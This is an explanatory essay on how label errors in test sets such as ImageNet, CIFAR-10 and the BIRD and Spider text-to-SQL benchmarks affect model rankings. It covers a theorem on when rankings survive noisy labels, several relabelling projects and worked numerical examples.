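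The most important assumption in Dorner and Hardt's theorem is that the right answer is the label most of the annotator pool would choose. By this definition, annotators can't be wrong as a group. If most workers would accept a photograph of one terrier breed as another, as ImageNet's yes-or-no question encouraged them to do, the wrong breed counts as correct. To avoid this, Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample. The test set's builder can then revise the instructions and hire people with the relevant expertise until labels are "truly noisy rather than biased".

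### When the worse model wins

So far, labels have been equally reliable for both models. Dorner and Hardt also cover the case in which they are not. Let B be the number of examples that only the better model gets right, and W the number that only the worse model gets right. The labels are correct with probability q_b on the first group and q_w on the second. The better model's expected lead is then

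(2q_b − 1) × B − (2q_w − 1) × W.

B is larger than W by the definition of the better model, so the lead is positive whenever q_b is at least as high as q_w, which the theorem assumes. The order flips if the labels on the better model's examples are so much less accurate that (2q_b − 1) / (2q_w − 1) is less than W / B.

Two models take a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and give the same answer on 900. Of the other 100, the better model gets 60 right and the worse model gets 40, so the better model's true lead is 20. The table shows the expected marks, with the better model's first.

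| Questions | Labels 95% right on both groups | Labels 70% right on the first group, 95% on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that only the better model gets right | 57 to 3 | 42 to 18 |
| 40 that only the worse model gets right | 2 to 38 | 2 to 38 |
| Total | 59 to 41 | 44 to 56 |
| Result | better model leads by 18 | worse model leads by 12 |

With labels 95% right on the second group, the order flips when accuracy on the first group falls below 80%.

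One wrong label can shrink the better model's lead by at most two correct answers, however many answer choices the test has. This happens when the label marks the better model's right answer wrong and the worse model's wrong answer right. Errors on 1% of a test set therefore can't reverse a true lead of more than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, the 2.9% of labels that reviewers could correct can't reverse a lead of more than 5.8 points. Many models adjacent in the ranking are closer than that, so whether errors reverse their order depends on which examples are mislabelled.

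When the condition for a flip holds, labelling more examples makes the test set more likely to rank the wrong model first. Collecting more votes on each question can correct the ranking. In the example, three votes per question would cut the worse model's lead from 12 to about 5, five would make the models nearly level, and seven would put the better model ahead by about 5. This works only if annotators make their mistakes independently, because extra votes don't correct a misconception they share.

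In the numerical search, single labels still did better than voting in two thirds of the settings where the labels favoured the worse model. This was presumably because the imbalance was usually too small to outweigh the benefit of more examples.

### The same models on new photographs

ImageNet-V2 is the best-known test of whether real rankings are stable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. They collected new photographs uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers, given instructions close to the original ones, looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each image. The researchers then chose 10,000 images that workers had selected about as often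 as the original ones, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

Every model did worse on the new test set, usually by 11 to 14 points. The table shows seven of the more than 60 models, with their ranks in brackets.

| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% (1) | 72.2% (3) |
| NASNet-A-large | 82.5% (4) | 72.2% (1) |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% (21) | 67.0% (21) |
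| Inception-v3 | 78.0% (23) | 66.1% (24) |
| VGG-19 (with batch normalisation) | 74.2% (43) | 61.9% (44) |
| AlexNet | 56.5% (64) | 44.0% (64) |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% (65) | 24.1% (65) |

A model's accuracy on the new test set was close to 1.11 times its accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points. Because the slope is above 1, the stronger models lost slightly less than the weaker ones. This is evidence against the idea that years of competition had mainly fitted models to the quirks of the old test images, since the newest models should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on a rebuilt CIFAR-10, with a slope of 1.69.

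They also made two easier versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs by choosing images that more of the workers had selected. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main version than on the original test set, 3.2 points lower on the first easier version, and 2.1 points higher on the easiest. Scores on all three versions followed a straight line when plotted against the original scores.

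Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how accuracy can fall while rankings hold, though they stress that it may not be the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, classifiers of skill 2 and 1.5 are right 92% and 86% of the time. If the images get harder and μ rises to 1, they are right 76% and 64% of the time. Both scores fall substantially, but the order can't change, because the classifiers differ only in skill. The model doesn't cover label errors that one classifier has learned to reproduce, because these raise its score without reflecting skill.

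ImageNet-V2 is relevant to label errors because people reviewed its labels by hand. About 6% of the images in the original test set had faulty labels, and if these had determined the order of the models, cleaning the new labels should have changed that order. But the cleaning may have missed some of the errors that matter most, because the workers again judged one category at a time. The models had also all trained on ImageNet's own labels and could have applied the same labeling patterns to the new images. With 10,000 images, each score is uncertain by about one point, so the changes at the top of the table may be due to chance.

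#### A dataset that nobody checked

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) designed ImageNot to be as different from ImageNet as possible while keeping its size. It has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, and none of the categories appear in ImageNet. They include unrelated things such as cleats and batter, whereas ImageNet has 147 kinds of dog. The images come from LAION-5B, which contains more than 5 billion captioned images from the web. A language model compared each caption with the dictionary definition of each category, and the closest matches became the dataset. Nobody checked the labels against the images.

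The researchers then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on ImageNot. Because they knew the ImageNet ranking, they could have kept adjusting a model until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they fixed in advance how many training runs each model could have, and widened the range of settings only if some model failed to train at all.

The nine models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. Each model's improvement over AlexNet was also nearly the same on both datasets, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that clean labels may not be necessary for measuring progress.

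This is a stronger test than ImageNet-V2, because the models were not trained on ImageNet's labels. But it doesn't settle whether label errors change the ranking of closely matched models. The nine models are milestones from a decade of research, and most are far apart in accuracy. Salaudeen and Hardt used the best-scoring version of each design, such as ResNet-152 rather than ResNet-18, so they did not compare small and large versions of the same design, where Northcutt and colleagues found their reversals. They also did not correct any labels, so the two rankings that agree are both based on accuracy on the original labels. It's also unclear how many of ImageNot's labels are wrong, because its low scores partly reflect more varied images.

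Salaudeen and Hardt also trained models on one of the two datasets and then retrained only the last layer on CIFAR-10. The models that started from ImageNot did notably worse, and the researchers suggest that ImageNot's noisy labels are part of the reason. This result seems to favor spending on training labels over test labels, at least for a builder who only needs the order of widely spaced models. Northcutt and colleagues would instead spend scarce money on test labels and tolerate worse training labels. Recht and colleagues, as quoted by Dorner and Hardt, also recommend "more costly expert annotations" for test sets.

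Most other evidence also suggests that rankings are stable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which reviews this literature, finds that ImageNet rankings stay largely the same whether researchers count a model's first guess, its first five guesses or any valid label. But Salaudeen and Hardt cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues in which rankings did not fully carry over to some smaller and older datasets, such as Caltech-101. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that, after ImageNet was relabelled, original and corrected accuracy were closely related among the weaker half of its models, but less so among the stronger half.

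### If the errors are systematic

The theorem can still apply when label errors are systematic, because it allows errors to depend on the example and on the models' own mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues would object that most of the errors they found were systematic, but the theorem requires only that labels be at least as reliable where only the better model is right as where only the worse model is right.

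Dorner and Hardt give a reason to expect rankings to survive label errors. Suppose the better model is right on everything except the hardest 10% of examples, and the worse model guesses at random. The worse model can be the only one that is right just on those hardest examples, where annotators also make the most mistakes. The better model is the only one that is right on some of the easier examples, where labels are more reliable. So if labels go wrong mainly because examples are hard, the errors favour the better model.

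Systematic label errors can also leave a ranking unchanged. On ImageNet, wrong labels added a little under one point to NASNet's 12-point lead over ResNet-18, so correcting them left NASNet ahead.

The argument that rankings survive label errors is weakest when two models are close and only one has had the chance to learn the labels' mistakes. Dorner and Hardt give the example of a worse model that trained on part of the test set. A marking program can also be biased. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a test whose recorded answer was "$5" and whose program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". Adding more test questions would not have helped, because the same program would have marked them. In a separate case, correcting a benchmark moved the language model DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second.

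Label errors affect the comparison of two models only on the examples where their answers differ, so a buyer choosing between two finalists needs to check only those labels. In the 1,000-question example, checking 100 labels would show which model scores higher.

### Hardt's doubts about language models

Hardt doesn't extend his confidence to current tests of language models. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, an October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, introduces him as believing that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". His essay gives three reasons why the stability of the ImageNet years may not last.

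Language models train on web text, and researchers don't know which test questions, or similar ones, a model has already seen. A worse model may score higher because it has seen more of them. Hardt proposes briefly training every model on the same material for the task before testing it. Prior exposure also makes label errors more harmful, because a model that has memorised a published answer key will reproduce its wrong answers. A worse model could then match wrong labels more often than a better one.

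Many language benchmarks combine scores from dozens of tasks into a single ranking, and the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average position across three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models are added that finish last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2. B still averages 1.67 and takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed and every label could be correct. Hardt writes that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way, and that more varied tasks make the problem worse.

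Developers increasingly use language models to mark other models' answers, because people can no longer easily judge the best answers. These judges tend to favour their own answers, and adding more examples does not remove this bias. Statisticians can correct for it with a small number of human labels. But according to Hardt, when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

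## The case that many test items have no single right label

Northcutt and colleagues and Hardt's group disagree about whether label errors change rankings, but both compare models on items that have one right answer. Other researchers argue that this leaves out much of the problem, because many photographs, like the one of a computer mouse with a keyboard and a phone, have several right labels. The task is then badly defined, and a model's score depends partly on how well it guesses which object the test's makers recorded.

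### Disagreement between annotators

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who worked on crowdsourced labels for text, argued in the 2010s that disagreement between labelers often carries information about the example. People may label a sentence differently because it is ambiguous. Test makers usually treat disagreement as noise and settle it by a vote.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, applied this idea to images. They had 2,571 Mechanical Turk workers sort the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into ten categories. Each worker sorted 200 images, with an obvious one every 20 images as an attention check. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 votes, about 50 per image. The researchers chose these images, which are only 32 pixels square, partly because people would disagree about them.

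When several people label the same test item, a test set can keep the share of votes for each category, known as a soft label, instead of reducing the votes to one label. Soft labels can change which of two models looks better. Suppose 60% of people see a cat in a blurry picture and 40% see a dog. Model A gives the cat a probability of 60% and the dog 40%. Model B gives the cat 99% and the dog 1%. Both models answer "cat", so they have the same accuracy. Cross-entropy, a score for which lower is better, multiplies the share of people who chose each category by the negative logarithm of the model's probability for it, and adds up the results. If the label is simply "cat", A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.01, so B looks better. With the soft label, A scores 0.67 and B scores 1.85, so A looks better.

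Peterson and colleagues also trained eight kinds of classifier on soft labels. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10's ordinary images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the test photographs least similar to CIFAR-10, so the votes contained useful information that single labels had lost.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), a study of test sets made from images that models get wrong, reports that the most common vote differs from the recorded label for only 0.8% of CIFAR-10 test images. The dataset's ten categories, such as ships and frogs, are distinct enough that few images fit more than one.

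Vote shares are also an imperfect measure of doubt. If all 50 people are only 60% sure they see a cat, all 50 will vote "cat", and the soft label will show no doubt. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) makes this criticism of CIFAR-10H. The study collected probabilities from each annotator instead, and models trained on them did about as well as models trained on CIFAR-10H's labels, with roughly 8.5 times fewer annotators.

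Disagreement among workers does not prove that a picture has no single right label, since they may not know dog breeds. Researchers studying ImageNet therefore had to work out how many pictures had several right labels and how many were just difficult.

### Three relabellings from 2020 to 2022

The first large attempts are now history, because fuller labels have replaced them, but they established most of the methods.

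In May 2020, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 of ImageNet's validation images, ten per category. For each image, they combined the recorded label with the top five guesses of ten models, which gave about 14 candidate labels. Workers first judged each candidate separately, using ImageNet's original yes-or-no question. A second group then saw the candidates that the first group had accepted most often side by side, and chose one label for each distinct object and one for the main object.

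More than a fifth of the images, 2,156, showed objects from at least two categories. In 650 of those, most workers picked a main object other than the recorded one. Although some of ImageNet's ambiguity is real, some arose because its makers asked workers a yes-or-no question about each label separately. For nearly 40% of images, workers asked this way accepted some other label at least as often as the recorded one, but they accepted far fewer labels when they saw the candidates together.

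A month later, *Are we done with ImageNet?* introduced labels called ReaL, short for "reassessed labels", for the whole validation set. Its researchers used 256 expert-labelled images to pick six of 19 models whose guesses together covered about 97% of the valid labels. If all six agreed with the recorded label, the researchers kept it, which left 24,889 images for people to check. Five raters looked at each image with up to eight candidate labels at a time, and accepted a label only if they were 95% sure the object was there. A statistical method then weighted the raters by how often each seemed to be wrong. For animals, the recorded label counted as a sixth rater, because ImageNet had taken many animal photographs from expert websites.

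The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images, which had no label. A model's answer counts as right if it matches any of an image's labels.

Because of the shortcut, nobody checks an image if its label is wrong and all six models have learned the same mistake. These are the errors most likely to distort a ranking.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* also contains early evidence that models learn which object ImageNet tends to record when a photograph shows several. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard, which have categories of their own. A model that named one of the valid objects at random would match the recorded label on about 30% of these photographs. Two of the best models of 2020 matched it on 71%. Learning the usual label raised their measured accuracy without making them better at recognising computers.

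Switching from the original ImageNet labels to the ReaL labels hardly changed the order of the models. Among the 30 models in the appendix of *Are we done with ImageNet?*, only two pairs of neighbours swapped places. The gaps at the top did shrink. NoisyStudent-L2 led BiT-L by 0.83 percentage points on the original labels and by 0.01 points, or about five images, on ReaL.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, then looked at what the best models still got wrong. They used 20,000 images for which Shankar and colleagues had reviewed the predictions of 70 models in 2020 and accepted several labels where appropriate. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 96.3% on these images, and five of the researchers reviewed all 676 of its apparent mistakes. To decide whether a yellow car was a taxi, they identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked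 up what its taxis looked like.

"When Does Dough Become a Bagel?" reports a manual review of 676 apparent mistakes that a model made on ImageNet. In 298 of them (44%), the reviewers concluded that the model's answer was correct or unclear, or that the recorded label was wrong. They judged about 41% of the remaining 378 to be major mistakes that would be obvious to a person, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle, so poorly defined labels don't account for every mistake.

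In 221 cases, the model gave an answer that none of the 70 earlier models had given, so nobody had judged it. The panel decided that in 140 of these the model was right or the recorded label was wrong. A list of accepted labels built from old models' guesses therefore underrates a new model that gives correct answers no earlier model gave. Vasudevan and colleagues corrected this for the models whose mistakes they reviewed, but they didn't look for lucky guesses among the answers already marked right, so their review could hardly lower a score.

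### ReImageNet

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, which relabels all 50,000 validation images from scratch. Seven annotators did the work after training in the researchers' laboratory. None was an expert in fine-grained subjects such as wildlife, though they included dog and car enthusiasts.

The annotators worked on 97 groups of related categories, so they saw similar categories together, unlike ImageNet's original workers. The median group had seven categories, and the largest, birds, had 59. Before labelling, the annotators looked through each category's pictures and wrote a definition to fit them. This was often necessary. For example, the category "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

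For each image, a detection program suggested up to five objects with boxes around them, and another model listed its 20 most likely categories, with example pictures. Annotators could accept, change or ignore the suggestions. They drew a box around each object that belonged to an ImageNet category. For difficult species they consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-checked wildlife photographs.

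The researchers kept changing the labelling rules during annotation. At first the annotators labelled every object they could find, including a few dozen pixels recognisable as a car wheel only because they were attached to a distant van. This made the labels depend on how hard each person looked, so the researchers limited them to objects that stand out on first viewing. They also added tags for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects that people recognise only by reading text, to handle questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun. To find more such cases, they gave several annotators the same images without telling them and compared the results. A second pass with the final rules was still under way at publication.

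| Objects in the picture | Recorded label is among them | Recorded label is not |
|---|---|---|
| From one ImageNet category | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| From several categories | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| From no category | – | 1,886 |

The last column adds up to 6,036 images, so about 12% of the original labels are wrong. Of all the images, 33.3% have several valid labels and 3.8% have none. Only 57% meet the assumption behind ordinary accuracy, that an image shows a single ImageNet category and its recorded label is correct.

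The 33.3% is well above earlier counts of 11% to 22%. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to the early rule of labelling everything, so a team that started with the later rule would probably have reported a lower figure.

The 3.8% is even less certain. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) rechecked 2,597 images to which ReImageNet's annotators had assigned no category. Those annotators had marked most of them "uncertain". The pool is larger than the 1,886 above, presumably because the labels were still changing. Using reverse image search and a multimodal model's descriptions, the new annotators found that 962 of the images did show an ImageNet category, confirmed that 655 did not, and couldn't decide on the other 980. Of the 474 images that the first annotators had firmly placed outside ImageNet's categories, 197 turned out to show one.

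### Why the error estimates differ

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set range from about 6% to about 20%.

| Estimate | Images judged | Who judged | What counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% (2021) | 5,440 that a program had flagged | five crowd workers each | fewer than three accepted the recorded label |
| about 20% (2021) | a sample of 1,934 | the study's authors and an experienced labeller | the recorded label was not the single best answer |
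| 15.7% (ReaL) | 24,889, with the rest taken as right | five crowd raters each | the recorded label was not accepted, or no label was |
| 12% (ReImageNet) | all 50,000 | trained annotators | the recorded label named no object in the picture |

The 5.8% figure leaves out errors that the program didn't flag. The 20% figure includes images whose recorded label is right but not the only right one, and ReaL and ReImageNet count those labels as correct. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, a 2024 survey of these efforts by the Prague group behind ReImageNet, still gives 20% as the label error on the validation set.

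The measured rate of label errors depends more on how an error is defined than on the annotators. By ReImageNet's own counts, the rate is 8% if an error means that a different category is right, 12% if images that fit no category are included, and 43% if every image without exactly one right answer counts.

Guo calculated the 15.7% from ReaL's labels. About 6 points of it come from images for which the raters accepted no label, a predictable result of telling them to say yes only when they were 95% sure. Without those images, ReaL's figure for wrong labels falls to about 9%, close to ReImageNet's 8%. Guo's figure for ReImageNet is 11.1% instead of 12% because it excludes the 2% of images that annotators marked as unsure.

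Expertise matters most for animals. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an earlier review in which ecologists helped check 13,450 images from 269 categories, mostly of wild animals. They found 12% of the labels wrong, and in some categories more than 90%. The error rate can also depend on a category's name. Kisel and colleagues report that almost all the photographs in the category "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, show domestic ferrets, which makes nearly all of its labels wrong. When they renamed the category "domestic ferret", most of the labels became correct.

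Two relabellings can also have similar error totals but disagree about individual images. According to Guo, ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the recorded label is right for 86% of images. Two relabellings with the same totals but randomly chosen errors would agree on about 77%, because most labels are right under both. The figures also imply that the recorded label is wrong under both for only about 6% of images and under just one for 14%. More than two thirds of the labels that are wrong under at least one relabelling are therefore right under the other.

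### Scores when several labels count

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet category, first against the original labels and then by ReaL's rule that any valid label counts. The table also includes two stricter tests that use only the new labels. One keeps only images with a single category, and the other uses image crops that each contain exactly one labelled object.

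| Model | Original label | Any valid label | Single-category images | One-object crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 91.5% | 77.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 76.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 77.9% | not run |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 76.0% | not run |
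| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | 74.5% | 65.8% |

The first three are supervised models, meaning they trained on ImageNet's own labels. Supervised models gained at most 1.2 points from the new labels, and the strongest, EVA-02, gained 0.05. SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text from the web, gained 2 to 3 points, depending on the version. The multimodal language models gained 5 to 6.

The partial relabelling that Kisel and colleagues published in March 2026 helps to explain the difference. It covered 625 categories and left out most wild animals. GPT-4o was right under both the old and new labels on 72.8% of those images, under only the old labels on 3.6%, and under only the new labels on 9.6%. The figures for EVA-02 were 84.4%, 5.8% and 5.7%, so its score barely changed because it lost about as many correct answers as it gained. Kisel and colleagues' rule for images with no valid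 label, which make up 4.3% of the set, gives every model some automatic credit.

The ranking of the 13 models changed only in the middle. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 stayed first and second, and the five multimodal language models stayed in the last five places in the same order. EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth, and the smaller of two SigLIP 2 models rose from sixth to fourth. These models were within about two points of each other on the original labels. The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7, which matters to someone deciding whether a general-purpose model is good enough.

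The new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones because they measure different things. If a picture shows three valid objects and a model names one of them at random, it is right a third of the time under a single label and always right under the new rule. A model that has learned to guess the recorded object gains much less from the change, so subtracting a constant from the new scores doesn't make them comparable. ReaL and ReImageNet also drop different sets of images. A score of 77.6% for GPT-5.4 on ReImageNet therefore doesn't mean that it has beaten an older model's 76% on the original labels.

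Images with many accepted labels were only slightly easier for EVA-02, which was right on 92.3% of images with six or more categories and 91.5% of those with one. Volkov and colleagues suggest that crowded scenes are harder, which offsets the extra chances to match an accepted label.

The choice of test can change which model appears best. SigLIP 2 is behind EVA-02 on the first three measures and ahead of it on the crops. The crops aren't a purer measure of the same skill, though, because supervised ImageNet models train on whole pictures and lose more than the others when the surroundings are removed.

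### If no set of labels is final

Supporters of this view have reason to doubt corrected labels too. If the original labels are one arbitrary choice among several, the corrected ones might be another, and it isn't obvious why the ranking they produce should be more accurate.

Volkov and colleagues accept the premise, as their title suggests. They argue that nobody can finish annotation at this scale in one pass, because annotators discover errors and badly defined categories only by labelling. They recommend publishing the labels with the definitions and rules behind them, inviting corrections, and revising the test set for as long as people use it. In their view, the best labels currently possible at this scale come from trained annotators who can see multimodal models' suggestions without knowing which model made them. On this account, corrected labels are better because the question annotators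 were answering is written down, and because others can find and repair the mistakes. They also warn that a cleaner test set may make people too confident in its results.

This is a good answer about how to make labels, but it doesn't settle whether the new ranking is right. Their own comparison of four sets of labels is more useful for that question. Each row of the table shows the same four models scored against a different relabelling.

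| Labels | Images scored | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, 2020 | 9,684 | 84.7% | 73.9% | 73.7% | 71.8% |
| Shankar and colleagues, 2020 | 19,549 | 96.3% | 78.2% | 76.9% | 75.2% |
| ReaL, 2020 | 46,837 | 91.4% | 77.5% | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| ReImageNet, 2026 | 48,114 | 91.4% | 77.6% | 77.0% | 74.9% |

EVA-02's score varies by almost 12 points across the sets of new labels. Differences in the images explain little of that, because EVA-02 scores 91.0% with ReImageNet's labels on the same 10,000 images that Tsipras and colleagues labelled. The four models rank in the same order with every set of labels, including the original. Each model scores almost the same with ReaL's labels as with ReImageNet's, although the two sets disagree about the recorded label on one image in seven.

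A ranking can be accurate without a final set of labels if every reasonable set puts the models in the same order. EVA-02 stays well ahead of GPT-5.4 under every such set. GPT-5.4 also stays ahead of Qwen3-VL, but its lead ranges from 1.4 points down to 0.1 points, which is about 13 images. The order of EfficientNetV2 and SigLIP 2 changes depending on whether a second object in the picture counts, and only someone with a particular use in mind can decide that.

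The corrections may also share a bias. In all of these projects, annotators saw labels that models had proposed, which can nudge them towards the models' answers. In Kisel and colleagues' first round of labelling, annotators didn't see GPT-4o's answers, and GPT-4o still gained 6 points, so the multimodal models' gain isn't only due to people copying them. The annotators then went back to the 2,972 images on which they had rejected the recorded label, this time with GPT-4o's answer included among the options but not identified. GPT-4o's accuracy on these images rose from 34% to 55%, which gives some idea of how strong the effect might be.

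Some of that rise came from better labels. On single-category images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, the annotators decided about half the time that their own first correction had been completely wrong. But nobody gave a second group the same images without GPT-4o's answers, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the rise came from the annotators being swayed by those answers.

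## What happened to rankings when language, coding and mathematics tests were corrected

Correcting ImageNet's labels changed the order only of models whose scores were already close. The tests that developers now use for language models contain far more errors, and correcting them has had mixed effects on rankings. Correcting a test of database queries dropped the leading program to seventh place. Correcting a mathematics test with errors in 42% of its problems raised scores but left the order much the same.

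### A database test whose ranking changed

Text-to-SQL programs translate a plain English question, such as "What percentage of cards without power are in French?", into SQL, the query language that most databases use. Many are agents, in which a language model can run its draft query on the database and revise it. The test's makers record a correct query for each question, and a marking program checks whether the agent's query gives the same result.

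The recorded query for the question about cards is wrong. It counts a card once for every language it has been translated into, so it puts the French share at 13%. The correct share is 48%, but an agent that gives that answer gets no credit.

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, looked for annotation errors in BIRD, which has more entrants on its leaderboard than any comparable test, and Spider 2.0-Snow, which has the longest queries. A reviewing program built on OpenAI's o3 model first investigated each question by running its own queries on the database. Two researchers then checked every question it flagged, and the whole team settled disagreements. The team also searched for similar mistakes in other questions and added errors from an earlier audit.

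They found faults in 263 of 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of 121 Spider questions (62.8%). The earlier audit had put the BIRD figure at 32%. The annotators had often misunderstood the data or the subject. Some took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, which leaves out kindergarten. Others excluded racing drivers who finished a lap or more behind the winner, although those drivers had finished the race. In 78 of the BIRD questions, the wording was ambiguous or left the form of the answer unclear, so the 52.8% includes questions with no single right answer.

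To see how this affected the ranking, the team took 100 random questions from BIRD's 1,534-question development set, which researchers use for scoring because the official test set is secret. They corrected 48 of them, rewriting the recorded query in 41, the question in 19 and the accompanying background note in 17 (some needed more than one fix). They then ran 16 publicly available agents on the original and corrected versions. The average score rose from 62% to about 71%, with 12 agents scoring higher and four scoring lower.

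The table shows nine of the 16, with ranks in brackets. The last column comes from another run in which the researchers corrected only the recorded queries, not the questions.

| Agent | Original | All corrections | Only recorded queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 71% (7) | 69% (13) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 69% (11) | 71% (7) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 68% (13) | 75% (3) |
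| Alpha-SQL | 65% (5) | 78% (3) | 76% (2) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6) | 81% (1) | 75% (3) |
| CHESS | 62% (7) | 81% (1) | 80% (1) |
| DTS-SQL | 60% (9) | 56% (15) | 58% (15) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 75% (5) | 70% (10) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15) | 52% (16) | 58% (15) |

Agents moved by five places on average. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.32 between the original and corrected rankings. With only 16 agents, the true value could plausibly lie between −0.2 and 0.7. Before correction, the ranking on the same 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample represented the leaderboard reasonably well.

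#### How much of the change is noise

Both rankings use the same 100 questions, so an unlucky draw of questions can't explain why they differ, but the corrected ranking might not hold on the other 1,434. A score of 62% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, and 14 of the 16 agents originally scored between 56% and 67%. After correction, the seven agents in 8th to 14th place were within 2 points of one another. OpenSearch-SQL fell from 2nd to 11th although its score dropped only 2 points, and GSR fell nine places while its score rose, so these moves are weak evidence of which agent is better.

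The change at the top is more convincing. Contextual-SQL led CHESS by 11 points before the corrections and trailed it by 10 afterwards, a swing of 21 points. The corrections changed CHESS's mark on 30 questions and Contextual-SQL's on about 26. If those changes were unrelated, the swing has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is about three times what sampling noise would typically produce. It is somewhat less impressive because it is one of the largest swings among 120 possible pairs. CHESS finished first under every version of the corrections the team tried, though the versions share most of their questions.

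#### Wrong answers or different questions

The last column of the table is the most relevant to label errors, because an agent may do better or worse on a rewritten question for reasons unrelated to the old label. GSR fell to 13th under the full corrections but stood 3rd when only the recorded queries changed, so its fall came from the rewritten questions and notes.

Wrong labels alone were enough to change the order of the agents substantially on these 100 questions. When only the queries are corrected, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.4 between the original and new rankings, barely higher than the 0.32 after the full corrections. However, not every agent moved the way it did under the full corrections.

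#### Which agents the errors favoured

CHESS gained marks on 12 questions where the only change was to the query recorded as the correct answer. On 11 of them, its answer already matched the corrected query, so the test had been marking right answers wrong. In five, the annotators had forgotten the instruction that makes a database count each item once. SFT CodeS-15B, which fell to last place, had made the same mistake on two of these questions and lost the marks it had received for them. A ranking flips when, as here, the labels are less reliable on questions the better agent gets right.

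The scores suggest that some agents had learned the annotators' habits. Four of the 16 agents use models fine-tuned (trained further) on text-to-SQL examples. On average, those four gained 2 points from the corrections, while the other 12 gained 10. According to Jin and Zhu, researchers use BIRD's training set only for fine-tuning, and its annotators presumably made the same sorts of mistake. Contextual-SQL, which fell from first place, wasn't fine-tuned in this sense, but it chooses among its candidate queries with a scoring model called "ctx-bird-reward", and the name suggests that its builders trained it on BIRD.

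The corrections themselves could also be responsible. The researchers revised each question for up to three rounds to reach agreement with the reviewer built on o3, an OpenAI model. Ten of the 16 agents run on GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, and they gained 11 points on average, while the other six gained 3. People made the final decisions, but the reviewer may have influenced them towards OpenAI models' reading of a question. None of the four fine-tuned agents runs on GPT-4o, so the results from these 16 agents can't distinguish between the two explanations.

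Corrections can also miss errors or add new ones. Spider's team rewrote 71 of the 121 questions in July 2025 to make them clearer. Jin and Zhu found that the rewrite lowered the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and added new errors to six questions. One new instruction defined a percentage of deaths as deaths divided by collisions, which could exceed 100%.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original problems written by professional mathematicians, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the current version and how it is marked. A model can run code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. Tier 4 holds the hardest problems.

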